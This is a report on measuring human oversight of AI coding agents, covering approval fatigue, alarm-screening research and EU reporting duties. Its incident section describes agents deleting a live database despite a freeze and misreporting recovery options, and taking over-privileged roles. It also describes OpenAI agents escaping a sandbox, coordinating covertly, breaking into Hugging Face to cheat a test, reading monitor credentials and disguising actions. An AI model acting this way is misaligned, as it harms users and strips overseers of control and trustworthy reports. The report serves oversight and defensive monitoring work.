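Simon Willison, a software developer, agrees that automated approval is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation that it is safe. He gives the example of a malicious package described in its instructions as necessary for running a project's tests. The command looks like ordinary setup, but the theft happens inside the package.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may keep manual approval for dangerous work, which would widen the gap. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure, and Anthropic advises reviewing changes to live infrastructure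 by hand.

Auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules, such as one that permits every Python command, and Anthropic says Claude Code restores them when the user switches to another mode. A developer who returns to manual approval to be careful may therefore let Python commands run without a prompt or a classifier check.

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode turns off and a person decides whether to allow the action. Approving it turns auto mode back on. Users can't change either limit. In a non-interactive run with no way to reach a person, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with other work.

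A security team could count these handovers. If wrongful blocks occurred at random at the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured in March, an agent would have to take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate twenty of them. Frequent handovers therefore suggest a persistent cause. According to Anthropic, the cause is usually that the classifier lacks information about the organisation's systems, but an agent might also be trying repeatedly to get round a block. The person's answer is also worth recording, since someone who approves every handover within a second is treating it like any other prompt.

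### When a supplier changes the default

Suppose a company's 100 developers use Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock and nobody has ever set a permission mode. Their sessions start in manual mode in version 2.1.282 and in auto mode in version 2.1.283. If each developer was answering 40 prompts a day, installing the update to fix an unrelated bug would mean people make nearly 4,000 fewer decisions a day, even if the company never decided to give the agents more autonomy.

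The agents have gained autonomy, but the company may still be safer. Moving from bypass mode to auto mode adds a check. An organisation therefore has to record autonomy and risk separately, because a change in one does not show whether the other has risen or fallen.

Such a change also invalidates any baseline that counts pauses. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Most of that increase probably comes from removing the prompts, so a team's agents could appear much more autonomous even if no developer changed how closely they watch.

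### A baseline for one team

A hypothetical team of ten developers illustrates how to tell these causes apart. The team mainly tracks how many consequential actions its agents take per human intervention. Harmless file reads don't count as consequential. An intervention is either an answer to a permission prompt or a person stopping or redirecting an agent, so the team first has to check that its tools log both kinds.

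Over eight weeks, the agents take 4,000 consequential actions and people intervene 400 times in an average week, or once every 10 actions. Eight weeks is long enough to smooth out a release deadline or a holiday. The team's security engineer will investigate if the number of actions per intervention stays above 15 for two weeks in a row.

Three months later, five new developers have joined, and half of the original ten have installed an update. The weekly figures now look like this:

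| Group | Actions | Interventions | Actions per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole team | 6,000 | 450 | 13.3 |
| Five new developers | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |
| Five original developers without the update | 1,800 | 150 | 12 |
| Five original developers with the update | 3,200 | 100 | 32 |

The team's average of 13.3 is below the threshold, but new users, who approve nearly everything by hand, are pulling it down. For the original ten developers, the figure has doubled to 20. The engineer should therefore apply the threshold to people who were present during the baseline period and start a separate baseline for those who join later.

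**Harder or different tasks** explain the small rise among the five who have not updated. They still intervene once every 8 actions when fixing bugs and once every 16 when deploying software, but deployments have grown from 40% of their agents' actions to two-thirds. More of the work is now the kind they check less often, and a mistake in a deployment can reach customers.

Claude Code's users as a whole have shifted similarly. Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent deploying and running software rose from 14% to 21%. The estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. Differences in the work can also exaggerate differences between people. Experts' instructions led to 140% more actions than novices', but the gap fell to about 40% once the researchers controlled for the kind of work,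 the model and similar factors.

The jump to 32 among the developers who updated could come from a better model that needs less correction, or from a new default. To tell which, the engineer counts prompts and interruptions separately. During the baseline period, these five developers answered 160 prompts a week and interrupted the agent 40 times in 2,000 actions. Now they answer 36 prompts a week and interrupt 64 times in 3,200 actions. They still interrupt once every 50 actions, so the whole change comes from fewer prompts, and the engineer confirms from the logs that the update switched their sessions to auto mode. If the agent had improved instead, the interruption rate would probably have fallen too.

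The team also tracks the share of sessions in which the classifier blocks something. Vorwerck reports that this share was about 10% at Gusto. If the invented team has the same share and runs 200 sessions a week in auto mode, the engineer could look into any week below 5% or above 20%, since the share would fall outside that range by chance less than once in a hundred weeks. A high share may mean that the classifier lacks information or that an agent is overstepping, while a low share may mean that risky work has moved to bypass mode.

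The team still needs planted tests to measure its catch rate, but the engineer now knows that the supplier made a decision the team had not made. If the team accepts automated approval, the engineer records who agreed to it and starts a new eight-week baseline. If the team refuses, an administrator can make manual mode the default again, and the five developers will again answer about 160 prompts a week.

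## Alarm and screening studies from medicine, aviation and security operations

Hospitals, airports and security teams have dealt with reviewer fatigue for decades. Airports have done the most to measure how often reviewers catch planted tests. Hospitals mostly record how often staff dismiss warnings, and security teams mostly count alerts.

### Why doctors override drug warnings

When a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact badly with another, the hospital's software can interrupt with a warning. The doctor then either changes the order or overrides the warning. Overriding the warning is like approving a permission prompt, because in both cases a person could stop an action but lets it go ahead.

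The usual figure for alert override rates is 49% to 96%. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, take that range from a 2006 systematic review. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, still gives that range, with a median of 87% for drug-interaction warnings. Rates vary widely even within Saudi Arabia. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at one hospital there overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction warnings. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports rates of 22% to 29% for a Saudi sample of 46,212 medication alerts of several kinds.

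Doctors may still be reading the warnings even when the override rate is high. In about 60% of the overrides that Alanazi and colleagues studied, the doctor's stated reason was that they would follow the warning's recommendation, either by monitoring the patient (33%) or by adjusting the dose (27%). The doctors picked these reasons from a list, which doesn't prove that they followed through.

There is better evidence that doctors use judgement in responding to warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors overrode 60% of these warnings when the patient had already used this type of painkiller. The published counts imply that they overrode 4% when the patient had not. Doctors who clicked through every warning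 would have overridden both kinds equally often.

Some warnings are also wrong. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide risk warning that appeared because depression was on a patient's general problem list, regardless of the reason for the current admission.

Someone has to assess each overridden warning to tell fatigue from good judgement. Ancker and colleagues cite a small study in which experts did this for drug interaction warnings. The only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of less important warnings that appeared at the same time.

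### Overload and habituation

Ancker and colleagues tested overload and desensitisation as explanations of alert fatigue. Overload means that people receive too much information to pick out what matters. Desensitisation means that a particular alert loses its effect as people get used to it. They used records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug warnings over three and a half years.

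The results favoured the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. If a clinician accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit, that is 0.6 accepted per visit. With a fourth reminder, the acceptance rate falls to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, so the extra reminder does not increase the number accepted. But the study compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have had sicker patients and less time for routine care. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference to acceptance.

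There was little sign of desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six new reminders, the one for flu vaccination, which many patients had probably already had by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. For the painkiller warning, the override rate was 40% in both 2020 and 2024, even though the yearly number of warnings had more than doubled. Habituation over months is evidently not inevitable. None of this contradicts the decline among Anthropic's testers, which happened within a single session.

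About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians overrode 88% of these repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Ancker and colleagues therefore suggest cutting repeats.

Hospitals have had some success in lowering override rates, but a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that staff are paying more attention. After one hospital retired irrelevant alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. If the pharmacists had been overriding 930 of every 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removed 500 that everyone ignored, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without paying any more attention. Fewer interruptions are still worth having, but a hospital would need to show that staff catch more of the dangerous cases before concluding that oversight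 has recovered.

Staff also bypass alarms, much as developers bypass prompts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* describes wards that deliberately disabled alarms because alarms had exhausted the nurses before. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them, so a survey that measured only fatigue would miss these staff.

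The case for removing uninformative prompts also applies to agents, but repeats are harder to identify. A second warning about the same two drugs for the same patient usually contains nothing new. A second prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks the same as the first, but the agent may have rewritten the script in between. Hospitals also have lists of known drug interactions, while no comparable list covers every command that could damage a company. Hospital reviewers trained for years in the subject of the warnings, but the person asked to approve an agent's command may not understand it.

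### Planted threats at airports

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons, but hardly ever see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses the button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was an inserted image. If it was, the screener checks the X-ray again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

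*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum on these tests must retrain and pass a test before they screen again. This is the closest existing equivalent to the proposal for agents because it combines planted tests during live work, a threshold set in advance and a required response.

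The largest study of these scores, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, covers 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of images. At that rate, a developer who answers 40 prompts a day would see about one planted command daily. The study compared screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of catching the item, which would raise a catch rate of 79% to roughly 85%.

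The scores do predict how well screeners find real objects, but they overestimate it. Screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of smuggled items. In the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and about a third looked unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it in a bag. A company that plants commands should likewise fit them to the agent's current task. A command to delete a database in the middle of a formatting job would be easy to recognise as a test.

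It is less clear that the programme improved detection. The average score at the European airport rose above 90% over the four years, but Buser and colleagues say their data can't show whether screeners became more skilled or came to recognise the stored images. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reasonably reliable score at first, but almost twice as many were needed once most screeners scored near the maximum. The study didn't track whether screeners whose performance had declined recovered after retraining.

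### Why people miss rare threats

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a threat fell from 50% to 1%. The effect can look like fatigue even in people who are fully rested.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there (a shift in threshold, in signal detection theory), but their ability to tell targets from harmless items (d′) did not reliably change. The shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. In most of the experiments, 2% to 5% of images contained targets, so the results provide little evidence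 about a prompt stream in which one command in 1,000 is harmful.

If rarity affects people the same way at permission prompts, rest breaks alone won't restore the catch rate, and forcing people to slow down may not help either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce the effect, including enforced delays and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

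Planted targets can improve detection by making threats seem more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% were the other. Detection of the frequently planted letter in ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. In another experiment, one letter was never planted, and its detection did not improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes similar to the letter planted most often, which may explain these results.

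A company that tests its reviewers of AI agents by planting only deletion commands may train them to look for deletions without making them any better at spotting a data leak. Real threats to a company vary far more than the two letters used in the study. Becker and colleagues think that varied examples from one category might improve detection of the whole category, but they haven't tested this.

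Feedback can help or harm, depending on which decisions it covers. Caruso and colleagues found that the bias towards "nothing there" was larger when people received feedback after every decision, probably because nearly every message confirmed that nothing was there. Feedback given only on planted targets always concerns a target that was present. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, planting targets raised detection even without feedback, but people who received feedback did better overall. This suggests telling reviewers of AI agents about the planted commands they miss, rather than congratulating them on every safe approval.

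Having two people screen each image is an alternative to planting test cases. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection over two-person screening.

### Time limits and neglected tests

European rules limit X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a stretch, a limit that seems to come from older research on attention rather than on baggage screening. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports an 18-week study in which 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a time. They caught fewer planted images as a session went on only when they had to inspect many bags per minute. In an earlier airport study that the paper cites, the catch rate among screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, but it held steady at a slower pace.

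Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider sessions of 30 or 40 minutes. However, the screeners in their study could stop whenever they felt tired, and the average session lasted 35 minutes, so those still working late in the hour may have been the ones who felt least tired.

The study also helps interpret the first example, in which a reviewer's average decision time dropped from nine seconds to two. Screeners made faster decisions as the session went on whatever their workload, but they caught fewer threats only when the load was high, so faster decisions alone were not a reliable sign of decline. An alert for reviewers of agents should combine decision time with the rate at which prompts arrive.

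An organisation can neglect its tests as well as its reviewers. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office found that some airports had not reported results from tests of their screeners, and that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US checkpoints, did not systematically look for national trends. Defense Daily reports that TSA officials passed on the testers' methods in one set of covert tests, along with a description of one tester. Undercover testers got weapons and explosives past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to Fortune (2015). Those tests covered the whole checkpoint and used people trying to beat it, so the result isn't comparable with scores on planted images. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a more recent classified audit of checkpoints that the TSA had left unanswered for five months. Whoever is responsible for alerts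 about agents will need a deadline for responding, and someone else should check that the planted tests still run and stay secret.

Airports have several advantages over companies that use agents. Screeners are trained and certified, and they do one task at a time before rotating to another. The categories of threat change slowly, and a bag can wait for a second look. A developer answers prompts in the middle of other work, and the prompts vary with every task. Companies can still adopt the second inspection. After a reviewer refuses a planted command, the system can show the real prompt that the command replaced, so the test doesn't let an unexamined action through.

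### Alert volume in security operations

A security operations centre is the team that investigates an organisation's security alerts. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a paper on blocking attacks, cites a figure of more than 17,000 alerts a week at a typical large company, over half of them false positives. Investigating every alert for ten minutes would take about 2,800 hours, or the full working week of 71 analysts.

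Such figures measure the burden on analysts, not the number of attacks they miss. Missed attacks are much harder to count, because a dismissed attack looks like any other closed alert until someone discovers the damage another way. It is plausible that tired analysts miss more attacks, but the measurements supporting this are much weaker than the airport data.

The label "false positive" can also mislead. The 21 analysts interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) attributed most alarms to "benign triggers", where a rule correctly detects behaviour that is legitimate in that organisation. Elastic's rule for bypass mode would produce many such alerts. An analyst who closes them quickly may be tired, or may know which build servers are allowed to run without prompts.

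Some security tools show analysts the most suspicious alerts first, often ranking them by how unusual the event is. *Cutting the Fuse* points out that ranking by unusualness works poorly when attackers use the system's own legitimate commands, because their activity looks normal. Agents pose the same problem, since a harmful deletion and a routine one can use the same command.

The analysts in this team may also receive the alerts about eroded oversight. The ten urgent bypass alerts a day from the earlier example would add only about 0.4% to a weekly load of 17,000, but analysts could easily miss them among the rest. A separate queue with a named owner would prevent that.

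Security analysts usually investigate something that has already happened, whereas a person at a permission prompt has to decide while the agent waits. But someone else can check both kinds of decision later. If a company logs the text of approved commands, a second reviewer can examine a random sample without time pressure and estimate how many the first reviewer should have refused.

### Normalization of deviance

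A sample of individual decisions can still look reasonable after the standard behind them has slipped. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this slippage "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster that killed all seven crew members.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for hot gas damaging the rings, but engineers found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it and concluded that the seal had enough margin, and the flights continued. When later flights returned with damaged rings, the engineers judged the damage against what earlier flights had survived, so each safe return widened the range of damage that seemed acceptable. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued that the weather was too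 cold for the rings, but their managers overruled them.

In Vaughan's account, people mostly followed the rules. They recorded the damage and discussed it in formal reviews, so better logging alone would not have prevented the accident. No single decision stood out as the point where safety failed.

Such a story looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Organisations relax many standards without causing an accident, sometimes because experience has shown that the original standard was too strict. A developer who stops reading test commands after a thousand safe ones may have correctly learned that they are usually safe. The danger is in treating a run of good outcomes as proof of a safety margin. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who approves every command unread still has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 prompts without approving a harmful one.

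A detection rule can drift in the same way if its baseline moves. The rule suggested earlier raises an alert when the share of consequential actions that people decide stays more than a third below the average of the previous two months. If the share starts at 60% and falls by 5% of its value each month, it is only ever about 7% below the recent average. The rule never raises an alert, although the share drops to 32% after a year. A rule that used the original 60% as its baseline would raise an alert in the eighth month.

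Shuttle engineers had time to inspect the recovered boosters after each flight, and the programme had flown only 24 missions before *Challenger*'s last. A team's agents can take thousands of actions in a week, so the team's standards can slip in many more small steps, each studied far less. The team therefore needs to keep its first baseline alongside the recent one. An owner who wants to accept less human control should have to support the decision with evidence such as planted-test results, since months without an accident may only mean that few harmful commands arrived.

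## Incident reports and the legal duty to report

A team whose standards have slipped may first learn of it from an incident. Accounts from Replit, Elastic, Anthropic and OpenAI are detailed enough to examine who noticed a problem with an agent, which records they used, and how long it took. But none describes a tired reviewer approving a harmful command.

### A database its owner found missing

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. According to SFist (2025), his instructions included "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted his live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives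 and over 1,190 companies.

According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin discovered the deletion himself on the ninth day of his experiment and then questioned the agent about it. It isn't clear how long the database had been gone by then.

Lemkin at first relied on the agent's account of the damage. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he later recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

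The freeze was apparently an instruction to the agent, not a technical lock. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced separate development and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. These changes limit what the agent can do, however it interprets its instructions.

Measuring how attentively Lemkin reviewed the agent's requests would not have helped, because the agent never asked him to approve the deletion. A rule that detects destructive database commands during a freeze could have alerted him sooner, but probably not in time to stop a command that finishes in seconds.

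### Four days of alerts on one laptop

On 23 July 2026, two investigations at Elastic led to the same developer's Mac. One started from a suspicious web domain the machine had contacted, and the other from alerts about the machine's behaviour, including one for an AI tool that had set a program to run automatically.

Claude Code opened a tunnel, a connection that makes a program on a laptop reachable from the internet. It installed files that would keep such tunnels running after a restart, and sent a username and password to a tunnel address. The sessions used options that reduce permission prompts.

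Elastic's software first raised alerts about this machine on 20 July, when it flagged tunnel and VPN programs as malicious. On 21 July it flagged a script that contacted an outside server, and on 22 July it recorded a jump in the number of programs that AI tools had started. Many alerts of that last kind are harmless. The delay was three days from the first alert, but less than a day from the session that worried the investigators most.

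The evidence came from the computer's records of processes, files and network connections, which could not show what the developer intended. Elastic concludes that the activity might have been serious, or might have been a developer using an agent to run a private dashboard remotely. Its account does not include the developer's explanation.

Claude Code's decision records might have helped settle the question. If the developer had approved each step, they probably knew about the tunnel. If the agent had opened it without an approval prompt, perhaps nobody had decided to expose the laptop to the internet. Elastic's rule for bypass mode covers one of the options in use, but Elastic does not list it among the rules that raised alerts. The investigators noticed the agent's actions but missed the earlier loss of oversight.

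### Three actions blocked inside Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic described three actions by its own staff's agents that automated approval had stopped:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.
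- An agent that someone had asked to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control.

The classifier's decision was the first signal in each case, and it came before the action ran. Anthropic gives no dates and does not say whether the user would have refused the action. The cases show that a check can work without a person, but not how well people were overseeing the agents. A list of successful blocks also leaves out whatever the classifier missed.

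After each block, the agent either found a safer route or checked with the user. If it found a safer route, the user may not have noticed the block. Someone at the company should therefore review blocked actions, even when the work finishes normally.

Blocked actions would also make good planted tests of the kind Reid and colleagues recommend. The billing case is especially useful because the command looks like ordinary setup unless reviewers compare it with the request. A company could show reviewers that command and a harmless version that grants read-only access, and see how many can tell them apart.

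### Warnings at OpenAI before the July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They coordinated through a message board they improvised on a shared internal service, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how to cheat on the test.

OpenAI's technical report lists several earlier occasions on which staff or monitoring tools had noticed something:

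| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the scan to a hacking test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
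| 5 July | An alert followed a crash that the agents' activity had caused | Staff opened a security incident, took the service offline and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual use of internal credentials | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The agents regained internet access on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. The alert came on 19 July, so OpenAI took eleven days to detect the renewed escape. Nearly eight weeks had passed since the first sighting in May.

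The detection rule worked on 27 June. Responders understood that agents were using the service both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, but the test continued. OpenAI does not give the on-call staff's reasons. They may have considered the scan normal, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses. If so, the alert resembled the "benign triggers" that make up much of a security analyst's work.

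According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. They treated the event as a break-in to one service, closed the weakness they had found and restarted the tests.

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. The two companies connected the break-in to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had collected and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. Neither company could have established this as quickly from its own logs.

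The break-in lasted from a Saturday to Monday. Hugging Face writes in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that, among other improvements, a severe alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI's new procedures give more weight to stopping. The company now monitors its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. A one-hour limit would have paused the tests before 14:43, when the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

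That limit might not have changed the decision on 27 June, because the responders were sure about what the agents were doing. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round a boundary. The list addresses the June failure more directly, because the person on call would no longer decide whether to escalate.

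OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI tested it on an incident it had already studied closely. A page also helps only if the person who receives it acts. OpenAI plans automated tests of its technical controls. It could similarly drill its staff by sending on-call engineers a realistic alert and recording whether they stop the test.

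### What the independent investigation covered

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

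Their investigation covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes, so the account of which employees noticed what, and when, comes only from OpenAI.

The investigators also found that, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Even so, an organisation that wants to reconstruct how it lost oversight should keep records that its agents cannot alter.

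### Would better monitoring have helped?

The OpenAI case takes up two rows here because the company responded to it in two stages:

| Case | Form of erosion | First signal | Delay | Would a detection rule have helped? | Would a measure of reviewers have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent ignored an instruction to ask first | The user found the database missing | Unknown | Yes, but blocking the command would have been better | No, the agent asked for no approval |
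| Elastic | Options that reduce permission prompts | Alerts about tunnel and VPN programs | Three days from the first alert | Yes, several raised alerts | Probably not, as there were few prompts to measure |
| Anthropic | None shown; a classifier made the decisions | The classifier blocked the action | None | The classifier already did the job | Only by using the cases as later tests |
| OpenAI, May to 5 July | Agents got round their isolation, and staff let the test continue | An internal team saw the message board | About 40 days until staff opened an incident | One raised an alert, but the test continued | Possibly, through drills for on-call staff |
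| OpenAI, 8 to 20 July | Agents got round the rebuilt controls | Unusual use of credentials | 11 days after they regained internet access | Yes, if it had raised an alert earlier and staff had acted | Possibly, through the same drills |

Detection rules look more useful than measures of reviewers in these cases, partly because of how the cases came to light. In a case of approval fatigue, the log contains an ordinary acceptance, and the person who approved the action is the one best able to explain the damage but has little reason to publish the story.

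### Why most erosion never reaches a report

An organisation whose reviewers have stopped reading prompts has no incident to report until a harmful command arrives. Suppose that reviewers at 100 companies have stopped reading them. Over a year, harmful commands reach ten of the companies, five of those notice the damage, and one publishes an account. Careless review led to harm at 10% of the companies, but the rate looks like 100% in the public record because the only careless company listed there was harmed. Nobody could work out the actual rate without finding the other 99.

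A real example is the decision at OpenAI on 27 June to let the test continue, which became public only because the agents went on to attack another company. If they had stopped at the network scan, the decision would probably have remained an entry in an internal log. Other AI companies may have made similar decisions that nobody outside has heard of.

Commercial interests also affect what organisations publish. Anthropic described its blocked actions in an announcement promoting automated approval, and Elastic sells the software that detected the tunnels. Neither company had a comparable reason to describe a case its product missed.

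Outside investigators face a different pressure, because a critical report might discourage companies from inviting them in. Wijk and colleagues say they were aware of this and that it influenced their judgement during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

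Public databases can't correct for what companies leave out, and they can add mistakes of their own. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, refers to permanent data loss in explaining why the event counts as an incident, even though Lemkin got his data back.

METR has called for independent investigations of serious misbehaviour by agents. According to The Decoder, these would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. To learn about oversight, investigators would also need to know who saw each warning, how many other alerts that person received that day, and whether they had the authority to stop the agent.

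### The European duty to report

Laws that require reports could fill some of this gap. Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applications, and a recruiter must approve each rejection. In spring, recruiters catch 80% of the bad rejections planted to test them, but by autumn they catch only 20%. The company finds no real applicant who was harmed. Does the law still require it to report the decline to anyone?

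Under the EU's AI Act, whether a company must report the erosion of human oversight depends first on the type of system. The relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that filter job applications (listed in Annex III of the Act) and safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I). An ordinary coding agent generally falls outside both lists, so these duties don't require a company to report that its developers approve commands without reading them.

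Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, including events that help identify risks. It does not generally require a record of how long a reviewer took or whether they caught an error. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the log must identify the people who verified the result, but it does not have to record how well they did so.

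Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to report a fall in that rate.

**Article 26** covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and comes closest to requiring a report. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend its use.

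This duty applies even if no harm has occurred. In the example, most of the agent's mistakes now get past the company's recruiters, so the company could reasonably conclude that the agent puts applicants' right to equal treatment at risk. It would then have to report the risk and stop using the agent.

But the company could argue that the instructions were written for attentive recruiters. The risk would then come from the company's own failure to follow them, which it must correct but need not report under this provision. The wording allows both readings. A provider could reduce the doubt by stating in its instructions how often deployers should test their reviewers and which results require them to suspend the system.

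The duty also gives companies an incentive not to run planted tests of their reviewers, because a test may turn up a reason to report. A company that runs none can more easily say it had no reason to suspect a problem. The general duty to monitor the system limits this excuse, but Article 26 does not specifically require tests of reviewers.

Deployers must keep the system logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short to detect a gradual decline in oversight. In the earlier example of a slow fall in human decisions, a rule with a fixed baseline raised an alert only in the eighth month. By then, a company that kept logs for the minimum period could have deleted the records behind its baseline.

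Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act's definition, quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

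A low score on planted tests is none of these. If the recruiters had approved real rejections that broke discrimination law, the case could qualify because it breached fundamental rights. The provider would then have to report it as soon as it had established a link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives shorter deadlines for a death (10 days) and for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure (two days). All these deadlines are counted from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so weak oversight can delay the report as well as cause the harm.

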